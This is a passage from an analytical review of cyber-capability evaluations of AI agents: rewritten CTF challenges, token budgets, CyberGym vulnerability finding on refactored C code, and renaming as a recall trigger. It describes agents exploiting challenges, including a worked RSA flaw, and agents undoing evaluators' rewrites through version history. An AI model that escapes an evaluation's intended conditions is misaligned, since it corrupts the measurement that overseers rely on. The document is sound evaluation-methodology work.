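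The published transcripts also show agents working from the code. In Primary Knowledge, one of the two Cybench challenges, the solver receives a short encryption script and its output. The script appears to use RSA, a cipher that relies on a public number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows those primes can compute the private key. Here *n* is itself a single prime, so the private exponent *d* follows directly from the public exponent *e*:

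*d* = *e*<sup>−1</sup> mod (*n* − 1).

On the original version, DeepSeek V3.2 first looked for small factors of *n*. It then reread the script, noticed the flaw in it, confirmed that *n* was probably prime and decrypted the flag. The version with new names and combined insertions was too long to display at once, so the model searched it for signs of encryption, read the surrounding lines and found the same flaw. An agent that remembered the trick from a write-up could have taken similar steps, but it would still have had to find the relevant lines in the longer file.

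In a failed attempt on the obfuscated version, an early syntax error led the same model into several detours. It had identified the encryption and was examining *n* when it ran out of tokens. Honarvar and colleagues think it would probably have succeeded with more tokens.

Higher reasoning settings made little difference. To compare configurations, Honarvar and colleagues calculated how often each would outperform another randomly chosen one on a given version of a challenge, counting ties as half. High reasoning raised this score from 46.4% to 52.4% for GPT-5.1 and lowered it from 60.4% to 56.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max, the score changed by less than 1.5 points. These results don't rule out a benefit from more reasoning on rewritten code, because reasoning uses tokens, and under a fixed limit a model that reasons longer has fewer left for reading files and running programs.

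### The token limit

Honarvar and colleagues set a limit of 200,000 tokens, which was well above what models usually needed for the original challenges but often too low for the rewritten versions. A comparison under this limit therefore measures how much effort the rewrite adds as well as any effect on memory.

Other evaluators of cyber capability allow far more tokens. AISI gives agents 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, 12.5 times the limit in the Evolve-CTF experiment. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports results for a set of 71 CTF tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, 250 times the Evolve-CTF limit. All ten models it examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. Harry Coppock of AISI is a co-author of both papers.

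AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models from November 2025 onward could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a decision about how dangerous it is. Five of the nine models in the Evolve-CTF experiment came out in November or December 2025.

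An agent that reaches its token limit would not necessarily have succeeded with more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports tests of two unnamed models on Cybench and InterCode with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. Gains slowed sharply after about 150,000 tokens. One model reached the 2.5-million limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget brought almost no improvement. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that the benefit of spending more varied by model. Cybench scores rose with spending overall, but GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because most of the challenges it could solve cost less than $0.80 to solve.

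In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver has to work out what a program does, usually from its compiled form. When they raised the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the challenges on which it had exhausted the $3 budget, and GPT-5 solved 10%. They take this as a sign that the models lacked competence more than resources. But the budget increase was less than twofold, much smaller than the 10- to 50-fold increases that AISI found useful.

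These results all concern unmodified challenges, where an agent may fail because it has no idea how to solve the puzzle. In the Evolve-CTF experiment, the agents had solved 98.0% of the originals within the limit, so they could evidently find the solutions when the code was clean. The combined insertions mostly added reading and searching, and a larger budget is more likely to help with that than with a missing insight. This may not hold for the obfuscated versions, where many agents could not make sense of the program.

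Honarvar and colleagues call the limit generous for the original challenges and say that larger budgets would be interesting but would take a great deal of computation and money. As a rough guide, AISI's runs averaged about $10 each with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, repeating all 24,960 attempts would cost about $250,000. Repeating only the 1,040 attempts on the version with combined insertions and original names would cost about $10,000 and would show how much of the 34-point loss came from the limit.

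Until someone tests the models with larger token budgets, 64.0% is a poor estimate of what they could do without memory. A real attacker can keep an agent running past 200,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of at a single limit. For rewritten challenges, that would show whether agents can solve the original and altered versions at the same rate with different numbers of tokens, or whether the solve rates differ however many tokens the agents have.

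### Reasoning and memorization

Honarvar and colleagues say that CTF families help disentangle "genuine reasoning ability from pattern matching". Their results show that agents can cope with large changes to a program's text. If agents had depended on recognizing the exact code, renaming should have hurt their performance much more. But several features of the experiment make it a weak test of other kinds of memory.

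The selection of challenges makes a stable score hard to interpret. Honarvar and colleagues kept challenges that earlier models could already solve, and those models may have succeeded because the challenges were easy, because write-ups were in the training data, or both. InterCode takes its challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. In one of the 14, the solver deletes a call that makes the program quit early; in another, the solver adds a call to a function that prints the flag. Milner and colleagues found that all six of their models worked out the flag for one InterCode challenge, rev-76, by reasoning alone, without carrying out an attack. With puzzles this simple and an original solve rate of 98.0%, a stable score cannot show whether memorization helped models solve the originals.

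Evolve-CTF changes only a challenge's Python source. The advice in the prompts stayed the same, including the instructions to run a file in the script-running challenges. In Primary Knowledge, the file of encrypted output also stayed the same because it is data. A model that had seen the challenge before could recognize it from the long numbers in that file. The flag was also unchanged, so a memorized flag would have earned full credit on all 24 versions.

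Some models have memorized flags from picoCTF. The "well-known" challenge whose flag DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled was from InterCode, and rewriting the challenge's program would have made no difference, because the agent never opened the program. To test for memorization directly, Benkraouda and colleagues gave models the text descriptions of 27 picoCTF challenges from InterCode, without files or tools, and asked for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two complete flags. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each matched at least four consecutive characters of the flag on 25.9% of the challenges, and a Codex model did so on 18.5%. Partial matches are weaker evidence of memorization, since flags often contain readable words that a model might guess from the description. On 61 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, no model produced a complete flag, and none had partial matches on more than 3.3% of the challenges.

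Benkraouda and colleagues then gave each challenge a new title or paraphrased its description, both of which Evolve-CTF leaves unchanged. They kept the program as it was and reran three models, each on the challenges it had solved before.

| Model | picoCTF, new title | picoCTF, new description | NYU CTF Bench, new title | NYU CTF Bench, new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
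| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

Scores fell more on the benchmark where models showed almost no measurable recall. On picoCTF, where models could recite flags, they fell by at most 5 points. If a drop after rewording measured memorization, picoCTF scores should have fallen more. A model that knows the flag may still recognize a challenge under a new title, and picoCTF challenges are easy enough to solve without remembering anything.

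Chance probably explains part of the loss on NYU CTF Bench. Each model had attempted each challenge once, and Benkraouda and colleagues retested it only on the ones it had solved. Some of those successes must have been lucky, so a model would have failed a few of the challenges on a second try even with the original wording. The researchers did not rerun the unmodified challenges to measure this. Honarvar and colleagues avoided this problem by running every version, including the original, five times and keeping the failures in the average. The NYU CTF Bench samples are also small, and GPT-5's 30-point fall is consistent with six failures out of 20.

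Evolve-CTF's main gap is that it has no control set of unseen challenges. All 16 challenges were public before the nine models were released, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 34-point fall would also occur on unseen challenges.

Evaluators might get suitable controls by taking challenges from live competitions, as Lee and colleagues did, and rewriting them before players post solutions. AISI also has private material that might be suitable. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said it had commissioned its own CTFs before it began adapting public ones. Any control would need Python source and a stored solution for Evolve-CTF to process it, and models would have to solve the original version often enough for a drop in their success rate to be visible.

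The speaker also said that AISI still uses public challenges, even though their solutions have leaked, because competitions record how long human teams took to solve each one. These times give evaluators a human baseline. Rewriting the code makes the baseline less useful because the times are for the original version, and people would probably need longer to find the relevant lines among hundreds that do nothing. Timing human solvers on the rewritten files would give a separate estimate of the added work, at least for solvers who had never seen the original.

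## Refactored projects and agents that look for vulnerabilities

Evolve-CTF rewrites short Python scripts, and renaming everything in them lowered agents' scores by less than one point. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, University of Chicago, October 2026) reports a much larger effect in real C and C++ software. The researchers refactored open-source projects while keeping a known vulnerability in place, then asked agents to find it. Average success fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on the refactored code. The agents could not run the programs, which probably explains why most failures were wrong answers rather than exhausted budgets. The study also has no control set of code that the models had not seen in training, so it cannot show how much of the fall, if any, happened because the agents no longer recalled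 memorized code.

### CyberGym and its scores

The tasks came from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, including FFmpeg, OpenSSL and QEMU. The benchmark draws on the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for crashes by fuzzing programs, or feeding them large numbers of random inputs. The median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code.

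An agent has to write a proof-of-concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability. The test programs contain sanitizers, checks that stop a program and print a report when it misuses memory. An input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. At level 1, the standard setting, the agent gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and can test any number of inputs on the vulnerable program. Level 0 leaves out the description. Level 2 adds a crash report, and level 3 also adds the patch.

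Scores have risen quickly. When Wang and colleagues introduced the benchmark, their best result was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks at level 1, with four hours per task and no token limit, and 85.3% of its inputs passed.

Ding and Wu also checked whether each input had triggered the intended flaw, and judged that 89 of the 1,286 passing inputs had triggered a different one. In HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, the model found an unrelated bug in the font-reading code, and its input passed because the fixed version happened to repair that bug too. Counting only confirmed hits on the intended flaw lowers the score to 78.8%. They also found that the description, patch or program versions did not fully match the flaw in the crash report in 22.4% of the tasks. A language model made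 most of these judgments, and Ding and Wu want independent validation of the verdicts on inputs. Even so, a CyberGym score can be off by several points on the original code.

Wang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's success rate on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older ones and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference. But the newer groups held only 88 to 142 vulnerabilities, and each model solved between 4 and 11 of them, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. At level 0, GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of all tasks and also 3.5% of the newer ones, though the second figure is based on only five successes.

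That check covers models from 2025. The newest vulnerability in CyberGym became public in April 2025, so the models that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2026 may have been trained on reports about every vulnerability in the benchmark.

### Neighboring versions of one program

A project's history is a series of commits, each recording one set of changes. CyberGym uses a single commit for each vulnerability, but the flaw is usually present in many others. Zhu and colleagues took projects in which an agent had found the flaw and tested the agent on neighboring commits with the same functions and the same flaw. They confirmed the flaw was present by replaying a working proof-of-concept input. The agent's result often flipped between success and failure from one commit to the next.

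For example, two adjacent commits of Mongoose, a networking library, behave identically, but the later one moves a small piece of code into a separate function, which puts two related calls in different files. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version, but in the later one it followed false leads until it ran out of budget.

Chance alone would produce many such flips. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts on original code. If that were its success rate on every task, two attempts on identical code would disagree 2 × 0.633 × 0.367 = 46% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report one outcome per commit, so a flip is weak evidence that the code change affected the result. They also started from versions the agent had already solved, so the neighbors could only match that result or fall short of it.

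Recall does not explain the flips well either. The neighboring commits are as public as the one in the benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues assume that frontier models trained extensively on them. A model that remembered the flaw from a public report could use that memory on any version containing the flaw.

### The refactoring experiment

For a more systematic test, Zhu and colleagues identified changes that developers often make, using 2,047 real commits to C and C++ code. They had a language model describe each change in general terms, sorted the descriptions into 48 kinds, and kept the 21 most frequent. A coding agent then applied one kind at a time to each project without knowing where the vulnerability was. For comparison, the researchers applied six synthetic changes, including identifier renaming, from earlier tests of code models.

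They rebuilt each rewritten project and ran its test suite. They had also fuzzed the original programs for 48 hours to collect more inputs, and kept a rewrite only if it gave the same outputs as the original for those inputs. Finally, they replayed the known proof-of-concept input to confirm that the flaw was still there.

These checks did not catch every difference. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 63 rewrites of three projects by hand and judged 58 to be equivalent to the original. The other five changed how the program handles a missing value. In the one they describe, the original would have crashed, while the rewrite uses a default. They accept these five because the missing value plays no part in the proof-of-concept input, but a rewrite that removes a crash does not preserve behavior for every input. Replaying the proof-of-concept input shows only that this input still works. If a rewrite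 blocked another way to trigger the same flaw, it made the task harder for a reason unrelated to memorization or how the code reads.

The researchers tested nine combinations of seven models and three agent programs. Each combination attempted each version three times, with a limit of $2 or 100 steps per attempt. The tasks were at level 0, so the agents received no description of the flaw. The prompt instructed them to reason from the source code alone and not to build or run the project.

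| Code | Average of nine combinations | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.8% | 63.3% |
| Synthetic changes | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| Refactored | 19.1% | 36.8% |

On average, refactoring lowered the success rate of all nine combinations, with a mean fall of 13.7 points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 19.3). The choice of agent program could make a larger difference. GPT-6 Sol's success rate on the original code was 53.3% in Codex, 30.0% in Claude Code and 20.0% in DeepSeek's program.

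The score rose in five of the 189 comparisons, which covered 21 kinds of refactoring for each of nine combinations. One kind of refactoring raised Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.7% to 26.7% and Claude Opus 5 from 26.7% to 30.0%, but cut GPT-5.6 Sol from 63.3% to 30.0%. The rises were small in absolute terms. The largest relative rise, from 10.0% to 16.7% for GLM-5.3, may only reflect a different number of attempts. The published rates for that refactoring fit 18 attempts instead of 30, and three successes would be 10.0% of 30 attempts but 16.7% of 18.

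### How many tasks, and which ones

The paper does not state how many tasks the main experiment used, but the scores imply that there were ten. On the original code, eight of the nine combinations have scores that are multiples of one thirtieth, such as 63.3%, 26.7% and 10.0%, which fits ten tasks with three attempts each. A separate count lists up to 18 rewritten projects for each kind of change, which is consistent with ten tasks in the main experiment and eight in a follow-up.

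On this reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's 63.3% is 19 successes in 30 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 46% to 78%. The true uncertainty is larger because the model attempted each of the ten tasks three times. Zhu and colleagues later ran the original tasks nine times each, and the average stayed between 62% and 65%. More attempts at the same tasks reduce the effect of luck within a run, but they don't show whether other tasks would give the same result.

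The significance test has the same limitation. Its units are the nine combinations, which all faced the same tasks, and three of them use the same model. The test shows that the fall was consistent across agents on these projects, but it is weak evidence about the other 178 projects in CyberGym.

Zhu and colleagues considered only tasks whose original version GPT-5.6 Sol had solved within 20 minutes, which favors the original code. Some versions of a program may happen to be easier for a model than others, as the flips between commits might suggest. If so, many of the selected originals will be unusually easy, and almost any other version will look harder. Rerunning the originals does not remove this bias, because they will still be unusually easy for the model.

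The follow-up addresses this concern with eight more tasks, which Zhu and colleagues drew at random without requiring that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved them. The model's success rate fell from 66.7% on the original code to an average of 36.6% on the refactored code, a drop similar to the earlier one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 20.8% to 9.8%, and Claude Opus 5 from 8.3% to 2.6%. Selection therefore can't fully explain the drops, although Opus 5's original score reflects only two successes in 24 attempts.

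### Wrong inputs and exhausted budgets

Almost all failed attempts in the Evolve-CTF experiment reached the token limit, and very few ended with a wrong flag. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of budget in only 20% of its failures on refactored code. In the other 80%, it wrote a complete input and stopped on its own, but the input triggered nothing.

These percentages describe 109 failed attempts on six tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because the agent had solved the original version of each and failed on most of the refactored versions. The researchers do not give the same breakdown for failures on the original code, so it is unclear whether refactoring changed the kind of failure or only made failure more common.

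A simpler explanation is the rule against running the program. An agent solving a CTF can usually tell when it has the flag, because readable text appears in the expected format. In standard CyberGym, a script reports whether an input caused a crash. An agent whose input fails learns this at once and can try again, so one that never succeeds may well continue until its budget runs out. The agents in the Chicago experiment had no such feedback and had to judge from the source code whether their input would work. When they misjudged, the attempt ended.

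This also affects how to read the budget test. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol between $1 and $8 per attempt on the original code and on six kinds of refactored code, chosen because they had lowered its score the most within their categories. On the original code, its success rate stopped rising at $2. On the refactored code, it rose until $4 and then leveled off at around 42%. At $8, four times the standard budget, its success rate was still 19.8 percentage points lower on the refactored code than on the original.

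At the standard budget, however, the gap for these six kinds had been about 34 points, so the extra money closed roughly two fifths of it. A larger budget directly helps only attempts that would otherwise have run out of money. At $2, about 70% of attempts on these versions failed. If a fifth of those failures came from exhausted budgets, as in the sample of 109, more money could have made at most about 14% of all attempts succeed. The observed gain was about 12 points. This rough calculation combines two different samples, but it suggests that the larger budget helped nearly as much as it could, and that the remaining gap consists of attempts in which the agent stopped early with a wrong answer. More money would not change those unless the agent could discover its mistake.

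Higher reasoning settings did not close the gap either. At the maximum setting, with the budget still at $2, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.3% on the original code and about 33% on the refactored code. Reasoning uses up the budget, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in the Evolve-CTF experiment.

### Why renaming mattered here

Renaming alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63.3% to 30.0% in the Chicago experiment but had almost no effect in the CTF experiment. Several differences between the two experiments could account for this.

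The first is what the new names convey. Evolve-CTF's random names mostly removed information. Zhu and colleagues had a language model choose the new names, and found that this had different effects from renaming by fixed rules. They suspect that the model's names were more misleading because it had fitted them to the surrounding code. Misleading names would slow down a person who had never seen the program, so a drop in performance after this kind of renaming is poor evidence of recall.

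Project size matters too. An agent can read a short script from start to finish, but in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines it has to decide where to look, and names are one of the main things it uses to decide. The CTF results support this, since renaming lowered performance more when the files also contained a lot of irrelevant code.

The tasks also require different work. In most of the CTF challenges, the agent had to modify or run a script, or reverse a short encryption routine. For the two Cybench challenges, Honarvar and colleagues used the easier of two prompts, which contains more information. A memory flaw in C can depend on the size of a block of memory, set in one file, and on how the block is used in another. The agent has to trace that connection and construct an input that gets past all the code in between, with no hint about where to start.

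Finally, agents had solved nearly all the original CTF challenges, whereas most combinations solved less than a third of the CyberGym tasks before any rewriting. A small added difficulty is more likely to make an agent fail a task that it could only just solve.

### Smaller effects in bug repair

A third experiment used large projects but let agents run the code. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (first released in August as *A Jagged Frontier*), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied bug repair in Python projects. The agent received a project and a bug report, and its repair succeeded if it passed the project's tests. The 54 tasks came from two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

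For each task, Mahmud and colleagues ran an agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. They tested four models, each in two agent programs, for a total of 17,280 runs. Each rewritten version combined three kinds of change, chosen at random from a list of 14, and the changes targeted a median of about 7% of the source lines. To check that the changes preserved the code's behavior, the researchers first applied each kind everywhere it fitted in three projects with about 43,000 tests, and every test gave the same result as before. They also confirmed that each rewritten version passed and failed the same task tests as the original.

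Counting each benchmark separately, scores fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and 6 of those falls were statistically significant. The largest was 6.7 percentage points. No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost the least of the four models in one agent program (0.2 points) and the most in the other (5.2 points).

The changes affected effort more consistently than they affected success. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost more on rewritten code in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%. The falls in success were concentrated in a few tasks, with three of the 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks accounting for about two thirds of the 6.7-point fall. If the effect is as uneven across ten CyberGym tasks, two or three of them could determine much of the Chicago result.

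As in the other two experiments, the researchers chose tasks that a model, here Claude Opus 4.5, could already solve. The table compares the three designs.

| | Honarvar and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Mahmud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 16 small Python challenges | About 10 C and C++ projects | 54 tasks in Python projects |
| Task | Recover a flag | Find a flaw without a description and write an input that triggers it | Repair a bug described in a report |
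| Could agents run the code? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names after renaming | Programming terms or random strings | Chosen by a language model | Mostly synonyms, for some local variables |
| Fall in success | 0.7 points for renaming, 34.0 for combined insertions | 13.7 points on average for refactoring | Up to 6.7 points |
| Unseen control | None | None | None |

The repair results make it less likely that large projects alone explain the Chicago findings, because agents that could run tests and had a description of the problem coped fairly well with rewritten code. But the comparison is imperfect. Mahmud and colleagues used simpler changes, and their agents solved between 76% and 89% of the originals on average, so they could handle more added difficulty before failing.

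Agents that could run tests still made some mistakes. In one run, a test failed after the agent's repair. The agent blamed the failure on oddly written text that the rewrite had produced, wrongly concluded that its repair was correct, and submitted it. In other runs, agents noticed the unusual code and tidied it up, or found the rewrite in the project's version history and undid it. An evaluator who leaves that history in place may end up measuring performance on the original code.

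### What the lower score on refactored code measures

One result in the Chicago study could point to memorization. Zhu and colleagues applied four of their refactorings in reverse to the original projects, and scores fell then too. If the refactorings had lowered scores only by making code more complicated, applying them in reverse should have raised scores. The fall in both directions suggests that departing from the original code lowers scores, as would happen if the model relied on its memory of that exact text.

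But other causes would produce the same pattern. For the main experiment, the researchers chose original tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve, so changes in any direction might make them harder. The language model that refactored the code may also have introduced awkward code or small differences in behavior, whichever direction it was refactoring in. Memory of a public report would also survive the refactoring, since Mongoose is still recognizable afterward.

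As a control, an evaluator could apply the same refactoring to private C projects with newly found vulnerabilities that the model has not seen. If GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 26 points there too, brittleness would explain its loss on CyberGym, and there would be no reason to attribute any of that loss to memory. Until someone runs that test, the drop from 63.3% to 36.8% is not an estimate of contamination.

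The difference may still mean that the original score overstates the model's general skill. CyberGym samples one version of each program, while developers and attackers work with whatever version they have. If performance depends heavily on how the code is arranged, a score from one version is a poor guide to performance on another. The refactored versions follow patterns from real development, so an average over them may predict performance on unfamiliar code better than the original score does. The weakness of this argument is that scores rose in only five of 189 comparisons. If refactoring simply produced another ordinary version of each program, it should have made the flaw easier to find about as often as harder. Either the originals were unusually easy or the refactored code was unusually hard.

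For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the more serious possibility is that the refactored score understates what an attacker could do. An attacker whose input is wrong can run the program, see that nothing crashes and try again, so the failures that made up 80% of the Chicago sample would not necessarily end an attack. Scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. GLM-5.3 solved 10.0% of the original tasks in the Chicago experiment, compared with the 85.3% that Ding and Wu measured. Their run included a description of each flaw, testing and far more time, so the 75-point difference has several causes, but it is much larger than any effect of refactoring.

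An attacker also needs to succeed only once, and the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Zhu and colleagues report that the gap between original and refactored code stays nearly the same from one to nine attempts per task, but they compare average success rates, which do not rise with more attempts. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, a success rate of 36.8% per attempt would give a 75% chance of at least one success in three attempts and 98% in nine. The real figures would be lower, because the agent fails some tasks every time.

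The previously unknown flaws that Wang and colleagues traced through project histories had been present for at least 969 days on average, long enough to appear in many versions. If success really varies from one version to the next, the score for any one version understates the chance that an attacker who examines several will find the flaw.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated pipeline that discovers vulnerabilities, validates them and writes patches. In one run on the Linux kernel, it validated 948 flaws that would let a local user gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, which is more than 600 times the $2 limit for a single attempt in the Chicago experiment. It shows that a determined organization can do far more than a $2 attempt without testing, but it didn't involve deliberately refactored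 code, so it can't show how much refactoring would slow such a search.

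## Identifier names as triggers for recall

Renaming identifiers lowered agents' scores by less than one point on short CTF programs, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 33 points on large C and C++ projects. Neither experiment directly tested whether names help a model recall a program from its training data. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *When Names Disappear*. They changed the inputs to published programs so that the right answers changed, then counted how often a model still gave the old answer. On one benchmark, GPT-4o gave the old answer 13 times with the original names, 5 times under one kind of renaming, and 2 times under another.

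This result is the most direct published evidence that names can trigger recall. In the same paper, one model lost accuracy after renaming but never gave an old answer. The experiments used general code, not security tasks. The four models, GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones.

### Two tasks and four kinds of renaming

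In one task, the model summarizes what a program does. In the other, it reads a program and an input and predicts the output without running the program. Names should help with the first task and make no difference to the second, since renaming a variable doesn't change a program's output.

The programs came from two public benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes (bundles of data and related functions, called methods) like those in everyday software. Their names are descriptive, with a median length of about eight characters. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems, and its variable names have a median length of about two characters.

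For output prediction, Le and colleagues renamed the identifiers in four ways:

- Placeholders such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1` show only what kind of thing each name refers to.
- Look-alike names are long strings of characters that are hard to tell apart.
- Terms from an unrelated field include medical ones such as `adrenaline_fd`.
- Misleading names suggest the wrong behavior, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

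### Names as legitimate information

GPT-4o graded the summaries against reference descriptions, and the researchers converted its grades to a 0–100 scale. The table shows the scores before and after renaming, with the change in parentheses.

| Model | ClassEval, whole classes | ClassEval, single methods | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 (−28.6) | 65.9 → 44.6 (−21.3) | 73.4 → 70.1 (−3.3) |
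| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 (−15.1) | 55.9 → 49.6 (−6.3) | 87.7 → 82.1 (−5.6) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 (−11.0) | 56.2 → 51.9 (−4.3) | 83.6 → 78.4 (−5.2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 (−19.8) | 56.0 → 48.1 (−7.9) | 77.5 → 78.2 (+0.7) |

One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. When the code used names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins. After the identifiers were renamed, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. The description was accurate but omitted the program's purpose, which the original names had made clear.

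A programmer who had never seen the class would lose the same information. Summarization is therefore a poor test of recall, because scores can fall a long way even when memory plays no part. Scores for the LiveCodeBench summaries fell less because the purpose of a contest solution is usually visible in the algorithm. For example, a function that makes each pair of opposite letters in a word match produces a palindrome, whatever the function is called.

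Misleading names can also lower a model's score. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four older models could choose which of two descriptions fitted a program. When neutral placeholders replaced the original names, three of the models stayed within 0.4 points of their original scores of about 99%. The same three scored between 73% and 79% when the new names came from the program that the wrong description belonged to. Neither version kept the original names, so the difference must come from the new ones.

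Shen and colleagues also tried a task where the answer was available elsewhere in the code. They chose 317 variables whose data type could be inferred from nearby operations, renamed only those variables, and asked three models for the type. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports that, in algorithm recognition, random names raised the share of correct implementations that models missed by 4 to 5 percentage points, but also raised the share of reported matches that were right. One possible reason is that models could no longer mistake a method for a particular sorting algorithm because it was called "sort".

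### Predicting outputs

For output prediction, Le and colleagues kept only programs with many branches, which left 37 ClassEval items and 96 LiveCodeBench solutions. The table gives the percentage of outputs that each model predicted correctly in a single attempt.

| Benchmark and model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval: GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
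| ClassEval: Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval: Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench: Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

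The sample size behind the LiveCodeBench figures is unclear. The paper describes five runs per item, which would make 480 runs for 96 solutions, but some of the figures, such as 98.6%, cannot come from 480 runs. Every figure matches a whole number out of 147 with the later decimals dropped, so they are probably based on 147 tests, each counted once. If so, Llama 4 Maverick fell from 118 correct answers to 83 with look-alike names, and DeepSeek V3 fell from 146 to 135. Both drops are larger than chance would normally produce, though DeepSeek's is only 11 answers.

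Le and colleagues attribute the drops in score largely to recall. They argue that familiar names let a model retrieve a memorized answer, and that renaming forces it to reason. If lost recall were the whole explanation, all four kinds of renaming should lower a model's score by about the same amount, since they all remove the original names. But on ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 scored 69.3% with look-alike names and between 85.5% and 89.8% with the other three kinds. On LiveCodeBench, look-alike names produced the lowest score for every model.

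Look-alike names are probably worse because they are easy to confuse. A model that mixes up two variables will follow the wrong value through the program and predict the wrong output, whether or not it has seen the program before.

### The changed-input test

To look for recall more directly, Le and colleagues took these steps:

1. They had GPT-4o write new inputs for each program, chosen so that the correct output differed from the published one.
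2. They removed cases with few possible outputs, such as true or false, where a wrong answer could easily match the old one by luck.
3. They asked each model to predict the output for the new input, using the original names, look-alike names and misleading names.
4. They counted the predictions that matched the old output.

Suppose a benchmark published the rainfall function from the first section with city readings of 2 and 4, coast readings of 1 and 2, and the answer 3. If the city readings change to 5 and 4, the right answer is 6. A model that still answers 3 has probably memorized the published answer.

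The next table sets the number of old answers on LiveCodeBench beside the accuracy on the original inputs, for three of the models.

| Model | Original names | Look-alike names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9%; 13 old answers | 68.7%; 5 | 82.3%; 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3%; 0 old answers | 91.8%; 0 | 97.2%; 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2%; 9 old answers | 56.4%; 5 | 75.5%; 3 |

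Both models that gave old answers gave fewer of them after renaming. Accidental reasoning errors are a poor explanation for the old answers, because look-alike names caused more errors overall and so should have made accidental matches more common. Variable names in contest code are short, but function names can be distinctive. One LiveCodeBench solution is called `makeSmallestPalindrome`, which could easily trigger recall of a particular problem.

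However, the counts are small, and they cannot be converted to rates because the paper does not report how many changed-input tests there were. Llama's fall from nine to five could be due to chance. The test also detects only cases where memory overrides the new input. It misses a model that recognizes a problem, remembers how the solution works and applies it correctly to the new numbers.

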